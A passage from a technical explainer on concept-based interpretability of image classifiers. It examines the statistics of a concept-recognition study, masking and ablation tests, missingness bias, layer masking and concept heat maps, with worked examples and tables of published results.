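A class with averages of 0.5 for unique concepts and 0.3 for misleading concepts gets a combined score of 0.6. Swapping the averages gives 0.4. The combined score had its highest correlation with accuracy, 0.521, at $\alpha$ = 0.55 and $\beta$ = 0.4. At these thresholds, the correlation with accuracy was 0.454 for unique concepts alone and −0.528 for misleading concepts alone.

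The names "unique" and "misleading" are stronger than the thresholds justify. A concept found in 7 of the 16 classes has a uniqueness of 0.5625 and still counts as unique. A concept counts as misleading if it is widespread, whether or not it misled the network. Widespread concepts can still be useful. For example, a ceiling helps to rule out a highway, even though it can't distinguish a bedroom from an office.

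The scores also depend on how thoroughly people labelled the photographs. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) describes ADE20K's object annotations as too incomplete for the study's purposes, and online workers were paid to add missing labels to 1,050 images. Missing labels make popularity too low and can make uniqueness too high. If clocks hang in two kinds of room but are labelled in only one, their uniqueness is 0.9375 instead of 0.875.

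### What 16 classes can show

Although the study used 800 photographs, each correlation compares only 16 pairs of numbers. The usual test for a correlation $r$ between $n$ pairs calculates

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed, in either direction, if the two quantities are unrelated. With 16 pairs, a p-value of 0.05 or less requires $t$ to be at least 2.14 in absolute value, so a correlation must be about 0.50 or stronger to be significant. For all concepts together, $t$ is 0.71.

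Xie and colleagues reported p-values for the last two rows of the table. The other p-values and all the 95% intervals follow from the correlations and the number of classes by standard formulas.

| Compared with accuracy | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of all concepts | 0.187 | 0.49 | −0.34 to 0.62 |
| Slope of frequency against recognition | 0.444 | 0.085 | −0.07 to 0.77 |
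| Recognition of unique concepts | 0.454 | 0.078 | −0.05 to 0.78 |
| Recognition of misleading concepts | −0.528 | 0.036 | −0.81 to −0.04 |

Only the result for misleading concepts is significant. The correlation for all concepts is weak, but its wide interval includes anything from a moderate negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one.

### The search for thresholds

Even the significant result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The reported p-values are correct only for thresholds fixed in advance, but Xie and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the correlations. They varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives up to 441 pairs, and picked the pair with the highest correlation for the combined score.

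With ten independent tests of unrelated quantities, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. This formula doesn't apply to the 441 pairs, because they are far from independent. Some pairs contain no concepts, and others are duplicates. For example, uniqueness thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55 select the same concepts, because no score lies between 0.5 and 0.5625. But even a simple correction for testing two groups, unique and misleading, doubles the p-value of 0.036 to 0.072.

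Xie and colleagues report a moderately strong negative correlation for concepts with a uniqueness below 0.7 at most usable popularity thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on one pair of thresholds. For unique concepts, the correlation became stronger as they raised the thresholds, as their hypothesis predicts. However, neighbouring pairs of thresholds select many of the same concepts, and every pair uses the same 16 accuracies. If those accuracies correlate with recognition by chance, the correlation will appear at many pairs of thresholds.

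A permutation test would take the search for thresholds into account, and it requires no new photographs or training. Each of 1,000 runs would shuffle the 16 accuracies among the classes, repeat the whole search and record the best correlation. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the original result if only 10 runs reached 0.521, but a plausible one if 200 did.

### Other differences between the classes

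A correlation that survived this test could still come from something other than recognition, such as uneven class sizes. The network trained on about 192 skyscrapers but only 64 airport terminals, which may partly explain the contrast between those two classes. But it did very well on snowy mountains after training on only about 79, so class size isn't the whole explanation.

Class size can matter more when two scenes look alike. The network trained on about 833 images of bedrooms and 96 of hotel rooms. If it can't distinguish the two, answering "bedroom" for both will usually be right during training. It may then label a hotel room as a bedroom even when it recognises the bed correctly.

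Indoor scenes could also combine high recognition scores for misleading concepts, such as floors, with low accuracy even if recognising those concepts never caused an error. Eleven of the 16 classes are indoor scenes, which may be hard to tell apart because they have many objects in common. They also contain floors, walls and ceilings, which often fill much of the photograph. As the discussion of full coverage showed, a large surface can get a high recognition score from maps that respond everywhere.

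One could check this by calculating the correlation for indoor scenes alone, but with 11 classes it would have to exceed about 0.60 in absolute value to be significant. The accuracies are also imprecise for small classes. Testing on 40% of the images leaves about 43 of airport terminals, and if the network classified half of them correctly, the margin of error would be about ±15 percentage points.

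### Class averages and single decisions

A relation between class averages can be the reverse of the relation within each class. Suppose the network classifies nine of ten skyscraper images correctly, with an average recognition score of 0.49 in each of the nine and 0.59 in the tenth. It also classifies five of ten office images correctly, with a score of 0.25 in each of those five and 0.35 in each of the other five. Skyscrapers then have both a higher average score than offices (0.50 against 0.30) and a higher accuracy, but within each class the correctly classified images have lower scores than the misclassified ones.

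The averages are 0.50 for skyscrapers and 0.30 for offices, so the class with better recognition also has higher accuracy. Within each class, however, recognition was better in the images the network got wrong. Averages can also hide a strong positive relation within classes, so the weak overall correlation isn't good evidence against such a relation.

Xie and colleagues describe the overall relation as weak and say that misleading concepts "may be hindering" the network. In their abstract, they go further and claim evidence that concept recognition "impacts decision making". The more cautious wording fits the data better, since they didn't test whether changing a photograph or activation changed the decision.

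They proposed several follow-ups to bring the analysis closer to individual decisions. One was to check which recognised concepts are shared by scenes the network often confuses. They also planned to identify the feature maps needed to represent each object, trace how recognised concepts affect later layers, and develop a measure of a concept's importance to the decision.

### Later studies of errors

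Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, compared filters instead of classes. For each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, they searched for the logical combination of ADE20K concepts that best matched the filter's active regions. One filter's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They then measured the network's accuracy on the images where each filter was active.

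The network tended to be more accurate when the active filter had a better-matching description (r = 0.31). With 512 filters, this correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the filters aren't fully independent because many are active in the same images. The relation is modest and accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy.

Mu and Andreas found the opposite (r = −0.60) in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The neurons with the best-matching descriptions tended to respond to crude cues. One neuron detected contradictions partly by whether the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second didn't. Mu and Andreas concluded that whether the relation is positive or negative depends on which concepts one searches for. This agrees with the idea behind misleading concepts, that a network can detect something well and be less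 accurate when it does. But an average over all the images that activate a neuron can't explain a particular error.

*Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) examines individual images using conductance, a gradient-based measure of how much of the class score passes through a unit. When the network wrongly assigned an image to a class, the feature maps most specific to that class often had lower conductance than they did for images that belonged to it. For example, Inception V3 classified an orange as a matchstick. The class score for a real matchstick came mainly from a few feature maps, while the score for the orange was spread more evenly over all of them. These maps don't have concept names, so the features they detect may not match anything a person would name.

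Two other studies connect named concepts to errors. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (2024) explains correct and false predictions separately, using the concepts that neurons have learned from scene photographs, including those in ADE20K. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) separates errors in a network's encoder, which computes the activations, from errors in its head, which turns them into a class. This distinction is useful because a network can encode the right concepts and still combine them wrongly. When ResNet18 correctly classified trucks, its activations strongly indicated relevant concepts such as "long", "rectangular" and "wheels". The errors seemed to be associated with images containing wheels or text.

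### Predicting and correcting single errors

In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) tested whether concepts can predict which images a network will misclassify. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and gave each class the same number of descriptions, such as "humps on back" for a camel. Their method ranks the descriptions from all classes by how well they match the image. The simplest version, with ten descriptions per class, uses the top ten. If six belong to "automobile" and four to "truck", it predicts an automobile with a confidence of 0.6. A second version gives more weight to higher-ranked descriptions.

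For one photograph of a ship near a road, the standard method confidently predicted "automobile". The concept method was much less confident because its top descriptions came from different classes, including "four wheels" for automobiles and "trailer" for trucks. So this conflict between concepts was a warning of an error.

The table shows the AUC, as a percentage, for separating correct from incorrect predictions with the standard confidence, based on class names, and with the rank-weighted version. An AUC of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. All the results use CLIP with a ResNet-101 image network.

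| Dataset | Class names | Ranked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.98 | 85.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.72 | 80.46 |
| ImageNet | 78.93 | 80.57 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.73 | 69.01 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 68.13 | 74.28 |

The concepts helped with satellite images but made little difference on the other datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because class names and ranked concepts lead to different predictions and therefore different errors. On EuroSAT, for example, accuracy was 30.30% with class names and 34.76% with ranked concepts. The method also wasn't reliable enough to catch most errors. On ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

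Nguyen and colleagues give better evidence about single images than class averages can, but their method predicts directly from the concept ranking, so the concepts affect the decision by design. Nobody builds a link between "bed" and "bedroom" into an ordinary scene classifier, so the result can't show that one exists there.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, started from an ordinary classifier and asked which concepts would correct a particular mistake. They trained concept vectors for 170 concepts in the second-to-last layer of ResNet18 and kept the 168 that reached an accuracy of at least 70% on held-out images. For a misclassified image with activations $h$ and correct class $y$, they looked for weights $w_i$ that minimise

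$$\mathcal{L}\Big(y,\; t\big(h + \sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big) + \lambda_1 \|w\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|w\|_2$$

Here $c_i$ are the concept vectors, $t$ is the rest of the network, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The other two terms keep the changes few and small. Limits on the weights prevent the method from adding a concept that is already in the image or removing one that is absent. In one example, the network classified a zebra as an African hunting dog. The method gave "polka dots" a negative weight and "stripes" a positive one, which means that adding stripes would make the correct answer more likely.

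Abid and colleagues tested the method on networks with a known flaw. In each of 20 training scenarios with five kinds of animal, one kind appeared only with a particular object or setting. In one scenario, every dog was in snow, so the network tended to misclassify dogs that weren't in snow. Abid and colleagues report that the method could identify such a planted association from a single misclassified image.

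This method changes the activations, so it tests more than whether recognition and accuracy vary together. But the weights describe a change that would correct the answer, not necessarily what caused the error. For example, suppose the network misclassifies a zebra because of its unusual pose, even though its stripes are clearly visible. If the list of concepts doesn't include pose, the method may correct the answer by adding "grass".

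## Testing a concept's effect by masking it

The correlations that Xie and colleagues found don't show whether recognising a bed leads a network to answer "bedroom". A removal test can help settle this. If the probability of "bedroom" falls when a researcher covers the bed, but not when they cover an equally large piece of wall, the decision depended on something in the bed's pixels. An overlap score can't show this, because a network can represent a concept without using it, as it does with ceilings in the background section's made-up example.

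Masking the bed's pixels tests whether the network's output for this image depends on the bed, regardless of which feature maps carry that information, whereas masking channels tests its dependence on those particular channels, which may also carry information about other things.

Covering the bed in the image and zeroing the three maps that best match beds can give different results. If covering the bed lowers the probability but zeroing the maps does not, the network probably uses the bed through other maps as well. If zeroing the maps lowers the probability but covering the bed does not, the maps probably also respond to something else the network uses, such as curtains.

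### Measuring the drop

A simple measure of the effect is the normalised drop, the share of the original class probability that disappears with the concept. If the probability is $p$ before masking and $p'$ after it, the drop is

$$\frac{p - p'}{p}$$

If covering the bed lowers the probability of "bedroom" from 0.80 to 0.50, the relative drop is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The same fall of 0.30 from a starting probability of 0.40 gives 0.75. A negative value means that covering the concept raised the probability, so the concept had counted against the class.

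The number needs a comparison because covering any part of a photograph may disturb the network. If covering an equal area of wall lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.72, the relative drop is 0.10, and only the remaining 0.275 is evidence of the bed's effect.

Softmax can also hide a large effect. With two classes whose scores differ by 10, the probability of the higher one is 99.995%. If removing the bed halves the difference to 5, the probability is still 99.3% and the normalised drop is only 0.007. Halving a difference from 2 to 1 gives a drop of 0.17. Reporting the change in the class scores as well therefore helps.

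### Concepts that can replace each other

A small drop doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant, because another concept may be enough to produce the same answer. The table gives made-up probabilities for a photograph in which either the bed or the pillows are enough for the network to predict "bedroom".

| Removed | Probability of "bedroom" | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | – |
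| Bed | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| Pillows | 0.79 | 0.0125 |
| Bed and pillows | 0.30 | 0.625 |

Someone who removed one concept at a time would conclude that neither the bed nor the pillows matter. This method can also overstate the concepts' effect. If the network needed the bed and the pillows together, removing either would produce the full drop of 0.625, and the two drops would add up to 1.25. The drops from removing single concepts therefore can't be added as shares of the decision. Testing every combination soon requires a lot of computation, since a photograph with eight annotated concepts has 255 combinations, but testing the 28 pairs is manageable.

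*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports real images of this kind, where a small patch was enough to classify an object but removing it did not lower the network's confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for such redundancy in a VGG network's decisions on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when they blacked out or heavily blurred the rest. For about 80% of the images, ten patches (about a fifth of the area) or fewer were enough.

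If an image has two such regions that don't overlap, each is sufficient without the other. Shitole and colleagues report a mean of 1.56 to 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, depending on the search method. However, their breakdown of the same results doesn't match these means. With the widest search, 79% of images had one region and 15% had two, which implies a mean of about 1.2. Some images clearly have redundant regions, but the number of such images is uncertain.

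### Switching off feature maps

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) introduced a simple measure for channels, which is how much the network's accuracy falls for each class when one unit (a filter with its feature map) is removed. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to sets of units in a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. They labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by their overlap with annotation masks, much as in Network Dissection, but the masks came from a segmentation network.

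They then set units to zero without retraining the network. For each class, they measured accuracy on a balanced two-way test, such as "ski resort" or any other scene, where guessing would be right half the time. The four units whose removal lowered accuracy the most for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the results of removing whole sets of units.

| Units set to zero | "Ski resort" against other scenes | All 365 classes |
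|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units, less than 1% of the layer, reduced accuracy above chance by 55%. Removing 20 reduced it by 89% and hardly affected the other classes. Removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, which rules out that any large disturbance would have done the same damage. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

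The experiment also avoids a weakness of Xie and colleagues' search, which used the same annotation masks to select maps and to score them. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on held-out images.

The result is strong evidence that the network relies on these units, but weaker evidence that it relies on snow, because the "snow" label comes from overlap and the unit may respond to any large white surface. Covering the snow in the photographs would test this directly. The study did find that units important to many classes matched their concepts better than units important to one class or none, which connects overlap with use in one respect.

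The measured effect of masking a map also depends on the value that replaces its activations, and zero is only one option. Suppose a map has an average activation of 5 in a bedroom photograph and 3 in a typical photograph, and has a weight of 1 in the "bedroom" score. Zeroing the map lowers the score by 5, but replacing its activations with the typical average lowers it by only 2. The drop of 2 measures how much more the map adds to the score in this photograph than in a typical one. The drop of 5 may also include disruption from giving the later layers a map with no activity anywhere, which they rarely receive.

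### Masking the concepts in a rule

In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) masked channels to check an explanation made of logical rules. Their method, CoReX, treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept. It uses a variant of LRP to find the filters highly relevant to the decision and the image regions where each contributes. A rule-learning program then looks for rules, such as "it is a teapot if the spout is right of the handle", that reproduce the network's answers.

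To test whether the network uses the concepts in the rules, Finzel and colleagues first set only the irrelevant filters to zero, then also zeroed the filters that appear in the rules. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases the network finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Images | Irrelevant filters zeroed | Rule filters zeroed too |
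|---|---|---|
| Faces with features in place or swapped | 0.9924 | 0.6689 |
| Faces, with women as the target class | 0.8708 | 0.8079 |
| Faces, with men as the target class | 0.8708 | 0.8673 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | 0.9367 | 0.9367 |
| Teapots or vases (training images) | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The network that checks whether eyes, nose and mouth are in the right places clearly depended on the filters in its rules. The teapot network did not depend on the filters in its rules, even though those rules gave the same answer as the network for 99.7% of the images. Rules can therefore match a network's answers almost perfectly while using concepts whose removal makes no difference to the network. Removing the teapot concepts may have made no difference because the test zeroed only 24 filters and others also respond to handles and spouts.

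The evidence for the rules is mixed, though Finzel and colleagues consider it strong support. A stricter test would also zero the same number of relevant filters that appear in no rule, to show whether the filters in the rules matter more than other relevant ones. In a separate study, four bird experts preferred heat maps combined with rules to either one alone. This suggests that people find the combination useful, but the study didn't test whether the network uses the concepts.

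CE-FAM, which the next section covers, also masks channels.

### Disturbing features from the image

Zeroing channels one by one misses redundancy between them, and there are too many combinations to try them all. In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* (2020), Wu, Su and colleagues instead disturbed many channels at once by changing the image. Their method, Attacking for Interpretability (AfI), learns one small pattern $\delta$ for a whole class. Subtracting this pattern from any image of the class should change the network's answer. They call the pattern a feature occluder, although it doesn't cover any object and people may not be able to recognise what it changes.

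The method looks for the pattern that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big(Z_y(x_i-\delta) + Z_y\big(t(x_i-\delta)\big)\Big) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_1$$

$Z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and the sum runs over that class's $N$ training images. The function $t$ adds slight noise and rotates the image by up to five degrees, so that the pattern can't work only by disrupting fragile filters. The last term keeps the pattern small.

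Feature importance then becomes concept importance in four steps:

1. For each position in each feature map, Wu and colleagues measure how far the activation falls on average when they subtract the pattern. They count a rise as zero.
2. They add up these falls within each map and rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. This gives one weight per channel.
3. They multiply each map by its weight and add the maps up. The result is a "meta-detector" for the class.
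4. They run images with and without a concept, such as stripes, through the meta-detector. The more its responses to the two sets differ, the more important the concept is taken to be.

Suppose the pattern for "bedroom" lowers a bed map's total activation by 5 and a lamp map's by 1, and raises a wall map's by 2. With the largest weight set to 1, the three weights are 1, 0.2 and 0. Photographs of beds then change the meta-detector's output far more than photographs of lamps do, so "bed" gets a higher importance.

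Wu and colleagues tested the method on 100 random ImageNet classes. Subtracting the patterns lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 87.7% to 9.7%, with similar falls for GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They also trained a small network to recognise each class from the meta-detector's output alone. This network was right 94.7% to 98.3% of the time, depending on the original network. When the channel weights came from the gradients that TCAV uses, the range was 83.8% to 89.0%.

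For a more direct test, they cut images into segments and treated each cluster of similar segments as a concept. Adding the five most important concepts to a blank image recovered over 74% of the original accuracy in all three networks. Removing these five concepts from the full image could reduce accuracy by more than 45% of its original value. In both tests, accuracy changed faster with their ranking than with TCAV's.

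This last test is the best evidence that the ranking reflects contribution. The first two steps find channels that an attack can suppress, which may not be the channels that matter most in an ordinary photograph. The fourth step measures a concept's presence, because any concept that activates the meta-detector scores highly. If the bed map also responds to sofas, "sofa" will seem important for "bedroom". A blank image with five fragments on it is also unlike anything in the training data.

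### What a black patch adds

Covering pixels removes information, but it can also add false edges to the picture. Suppose a filter subtracts the brightness of each pixel from that of its right-hand neighbour. On an even wall with a brightness of 0.8, the result is 0 everywhere. If a black patch covers part of the wall, the filter gives −0.8 at the patch's left edge and 0.8 at its right edge. ReLU removes the negative value, but the later layers still receive a strong edge that was not in the original picture. A mid-grey patch with a brightness of 0.5 produces a weaker false edge of 0.3.

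Such images can also be unlike anything the network has trained on, and the resulting errors are called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this bias by blacking out 16 × 16 patches in ImageNet photographs. As more patches were removed, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. These predictions make some sense, because scattered black squares look like a crossword.

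The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had removed a quarter of the image, the new predictions were largely unrelated to its content. A normalised drop would therefore partly measure the network's response to black squares.

The bias carries over to explanations that rely on masking, such as LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to predict the network's output from the regions still visible. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours filling the hidden regions. The regions LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those it ranked highest with another little more than random choices would. Removing LIME's top regions also changed the network's answers about as fast as removing random regions did.

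Training the network on images with half of their patches missing largely removed the problem. But retraining produces a different network, which may rely on beds more or less than the original did. Vision transformers can instead leave patches out completely, but a convolutional network can't because its filters slide over an unbroken grid.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction called MCal that needs less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and applies one linear step to the class scores. They fit this step so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete one. In one of their examples, a network recognised a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after they masked irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible.

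They measure the bias as how much the class frequencies on masked images differ from those on complete images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a network labels half of the complete scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 10% of the masked scans "tumour" and 90% "healthy", the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A bias of 0 means that masking leaves the frequencies unchanged.

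Sridhar and colleagues found that the correction reduced this bias and often did as well as retraining, but their image tests used a vision transformer on medical images. The correction is always trained to reproduce the original answer, even when the mask hides the tumour itself. When used to test concepts, it could therefore cancel part of the drop that a removal test is supposed to measure.

### Carrying the mask through the layers

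Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to make a convolutional network process only the visible part of an image without retraining. Their method, layer masking, applies the mask again at every layer instead of only once to the photograph. Each convolutional or pooling layer $g$ with a window of width $k$ becomes

$$g_m(x, m) = \big(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

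Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $m$ is 1 at visible positions and 0 at hidden ones. The calculation has three parts:

- **Padding.** The method deletes the values at hidden positions and fills a strip along the edge of the hidden region with averages of the neighbouring visible values. It works inwards one position at a time until the strip is $k$ positions wide.
- **Filtering.** The layer then runs as usual on the padded input. If the visible values next to the edge are all 6, the strip also contains 6s, and a filter that subtracts neighbours gives 0. With zeros in the hidden region it would have found an edge of size 6.
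- **Updating the mask.** A position in the output counts as visible if at least one position in its window was visible. Max pooling on the mask gives exactly this result.

Before computing the class scores, many networks average each feature map over all its positions. Layer masking divides this average by the fraction of positions that are visible. If two of four positions are hidden and count as zero, and the other two contain 3s, the average is 1.5, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 3.

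The hidden region shrinks with each layer. With windows three positions wide, a hidden strip of five positions shrinks to three after the first layer, one after the second and none after the third. From then on, every position counts as visible, and the positions that were hidden contain values derived from their surroundings. For a small object, the method is therefore closer to smoothly filling in the region than to leaving it empty.

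Balasubramanian and Feizi compared this method with black and grey patches on ResNet-50. They removed segments in random order, and the table shows accuracy averaged over the full range from none of the image removed to all of it. Quickshift and SLIC are programs that group similar neighbouring pixels into irregular segments.

| Segments | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 squares | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
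| SLIC | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| Quickshift | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |

Layer masking helped most with small squares. With black squares, removing patches at random lowered accuracy more than removing the most important patches first (0.181 against 0.340). The important patches are adjacent and form one dark area, while random ones form the crossword pattern.

However, a good mask must hide the object as well as keep accuracy high, because a method that hid nothing would score best on accuracy.

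### The outline of the missing object

A black mask with the outline of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To test how much this matters, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the relevant object with a mask of exactly its shape and measured accuracy. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each to the opposite corner and measured accuracy again. The rearranged mask has the same colour and area but not the object's outline.

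Moving the mask exposes part of the object, so accuracy should rise. A small rise suggests the outline had already revealed the class. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy before the mask was moved and the highest after, so it was the least affected by the outline.

Simple patches can make accuracy too high or too low. Black or grey patches over sunglasses and obelisks left it too high because they resembled the missing objects in shape and colour. A researcher would then overestimate how much the network relied on the surroundings. A black patch over a prairie grouse often led the network to answer "black grouse", so accuracy fell too far and the surroundings seemed less useful than they were.

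Training on images with grey patches doesn't fully solve this. A ResNet-50 trained this way handled grey areas well, but for classes such as sunglasses it still appeared to use the outline of the mask.

### Concepts from automatic segmentation

Layer masking requires knowing which pixels belong to the concept. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) combines layer masking with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and parts in almost any image without instructions about what to outline. The resulting method, HU-MCD, can therefore find concepts without annotation masks.

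They took 400 training images from each of ten ImageNet classes and kept segments that cover at least 1% of an image. They ran each segment through ResNet-50 with the rest of the image masked, and grouped segments with similar activations. Each group is a concept, such as a wheel or the sky. Several directions, rather than a single vector, together describe how a concept's segments vary.

The method then splits the activations $\phi$ before the class scores into one part $\phi_k$ for each concept and a remainder $\phi_\perp$ that no concept covers. Since a class score is a weighted sum of these activations, it splits in the same way (leaving out the constant bias):

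$$y_c = \sum_k w_c \cdot \phi_k + w_c \cdot \phi_\perp$$

The size of $\phi_k$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and $w_c \cdot \phi_k$ is the concept's contribution to the class score. A score of 10 for "tailed frog" might consist of 5 from the frog's body, 2 from a human hand, 1 from leaves and a remainder of 2. The method did find human hands as a concept for this class, probably because people often hold the frog in photographs. The score can be split this way only if every calculation after the layer is linear.

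Grobrügge and colleagues also changed layer masking, because padding can smooth away the outline of a well-cut segment, so that a tyre, for example, loses its shape. They start masking only after the first convolutional layer, so that information from a narrow band of pixels around the segment still reaches the rest of the network. If the segment covers more than 25% of the image, they shrink it, because a large background segment would otherwise reveal the outline of the object in front of it. The band of pixels helps the network recognise a tyre on its own, but in a removal test it could reveal what was removed.

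HU-MCD's faithfulness was tested by removing concepts from 500 validation images in order of their contribution and, in a second test, by adding them to a fully masked image. If the order is right, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. When concepts were removed, HU-MCD did better than two earlier methods, ACE and MCD. ACE also groups image segments but pads and rescales them, while MCD, which HU-MCD builds on, works on the coarse grid of a feature map. When concepts were added, HU-MCD did better than MCD or about as well, and ACE did about as well as a random order.

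The comparison tests the segments and the scores together. Masking a segment that closely fits an object removes more of the object per pixel than masking a coarse block, so accuracy would fall faster even if both methods ranked the concepts equally well. Giving every method the same segments would isolate the effect of the scores.

In one study, 41 participants each saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five groups of examples it belonged to. They could also choose several groups or none.

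| Method | Correct choices | Concepts people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.24% | 67.12% |
| ACE | 42.93% | 45.66% |
| MCD | 31.22% | 50.34% |

Someone picking a group at random would be right 20% of the time. The researchers excluded people who scored below that, which may have raised all three figures a little. The study is good evidence that people can tell HU-MCD's concepts apart.

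*ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method based on sparse autoencoders, argues that HU-MCD finds mostly whole objects, parts and backgrounds, and has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes. For example, HU-MCD might find "airplane" but not separate military from commercial aircraft. Pixel masking in general has this limit, because a zebra's stripes can't be cut out separately from the zebra.

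### When the surroundings imply the object

No replacement value is neutral for every image, so a careful test uses several. If covering the bed gives a drop of 0.40 with black, 0.12 with grey and 0.10 with layer masking, most of the 0.40 drop probably comes from the black patch. Similar drops across colours are reassuring, but the mask's outline is the same each time and could still have an effect. A looser mask, such as a rectangle, hides the bed's outline but may also cover the pillows and the nightstand. The network may also associate the rectangle with a class such as "crate".

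Generating a realistic background instead avoids false edges and strange colours. But Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a program filling in a dog's missing snout may draw another snout. If the bed is masked in an image of a bedroom, the program could draw a new one between the two nightstands.

The classifier can also infer a covered bed from its surroundings, without any new pixels. A receptive field in AlexNet's last convolutional layer is wide enough that it might include both nightstands and a strip of carpet, so a map that responds to beds may stay active over the covered area. Masking would then remove the bed from the photograph but not its representation from the network, and an unchanged probability would be poor evidence that the network doesn't use the bed concept.

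One can check this by measuring the concept's presence again after masking. Suppose a concept vector for "bed" scores 8 on the original photograph and averages 2 on rooms without a bed. If the score after masking is still 7, the mask has hardly removed the concept. If it falls to 2 while the probability of "bedroom" stays at 0.80, the network either doesn't use the bed or can use something else when the bed is hidden. Covering the nightstands as well would help separate these explanations, although each added patch makes the photograph less like the network's training images.

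## Showing where a concept acts in an image

A concept heat map shows where in a photograph the network's activations match a concept, whereas covering a bed and measuring the drop in the "bedroom" probability gives one number for the whole photograph. The simplest heat map requires only a concept vector with one weight per feature map, such as the difference of means.

### From concept vector to heat map

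The calculation multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, use this formula for everything except the stretching:

$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $v_k$ is the concept's weight for feature map $k$. Grad-CAM uses the same formula but takes its weights from the gradients of a class score.

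Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each a grid of 2 × 2 positions, and the vector for "bed" is (2, −1).

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 |

Each position stands for a quarter of the photograph, so the stretched heat map is brightest in the top left and dimmer in the top right.

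This calculation doesn't use a class score, so the heat map shows where a concept is present but not how much it contributes to a class score. Suppose the "bedroom" score is 0.5 times the sum of map 1 plus 0.25 times the sum of map 2, while the "corridor" score gives map 1 a weight of 0 and map 2 a weight of 0.25. Map 1 then adds 3 to the "bedroom" score and nothing to the "corridor" score, but the heat map for "bed" is the same for both classes. It would still be the same if neither class used map 1.

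### Combining the heat map with a class score

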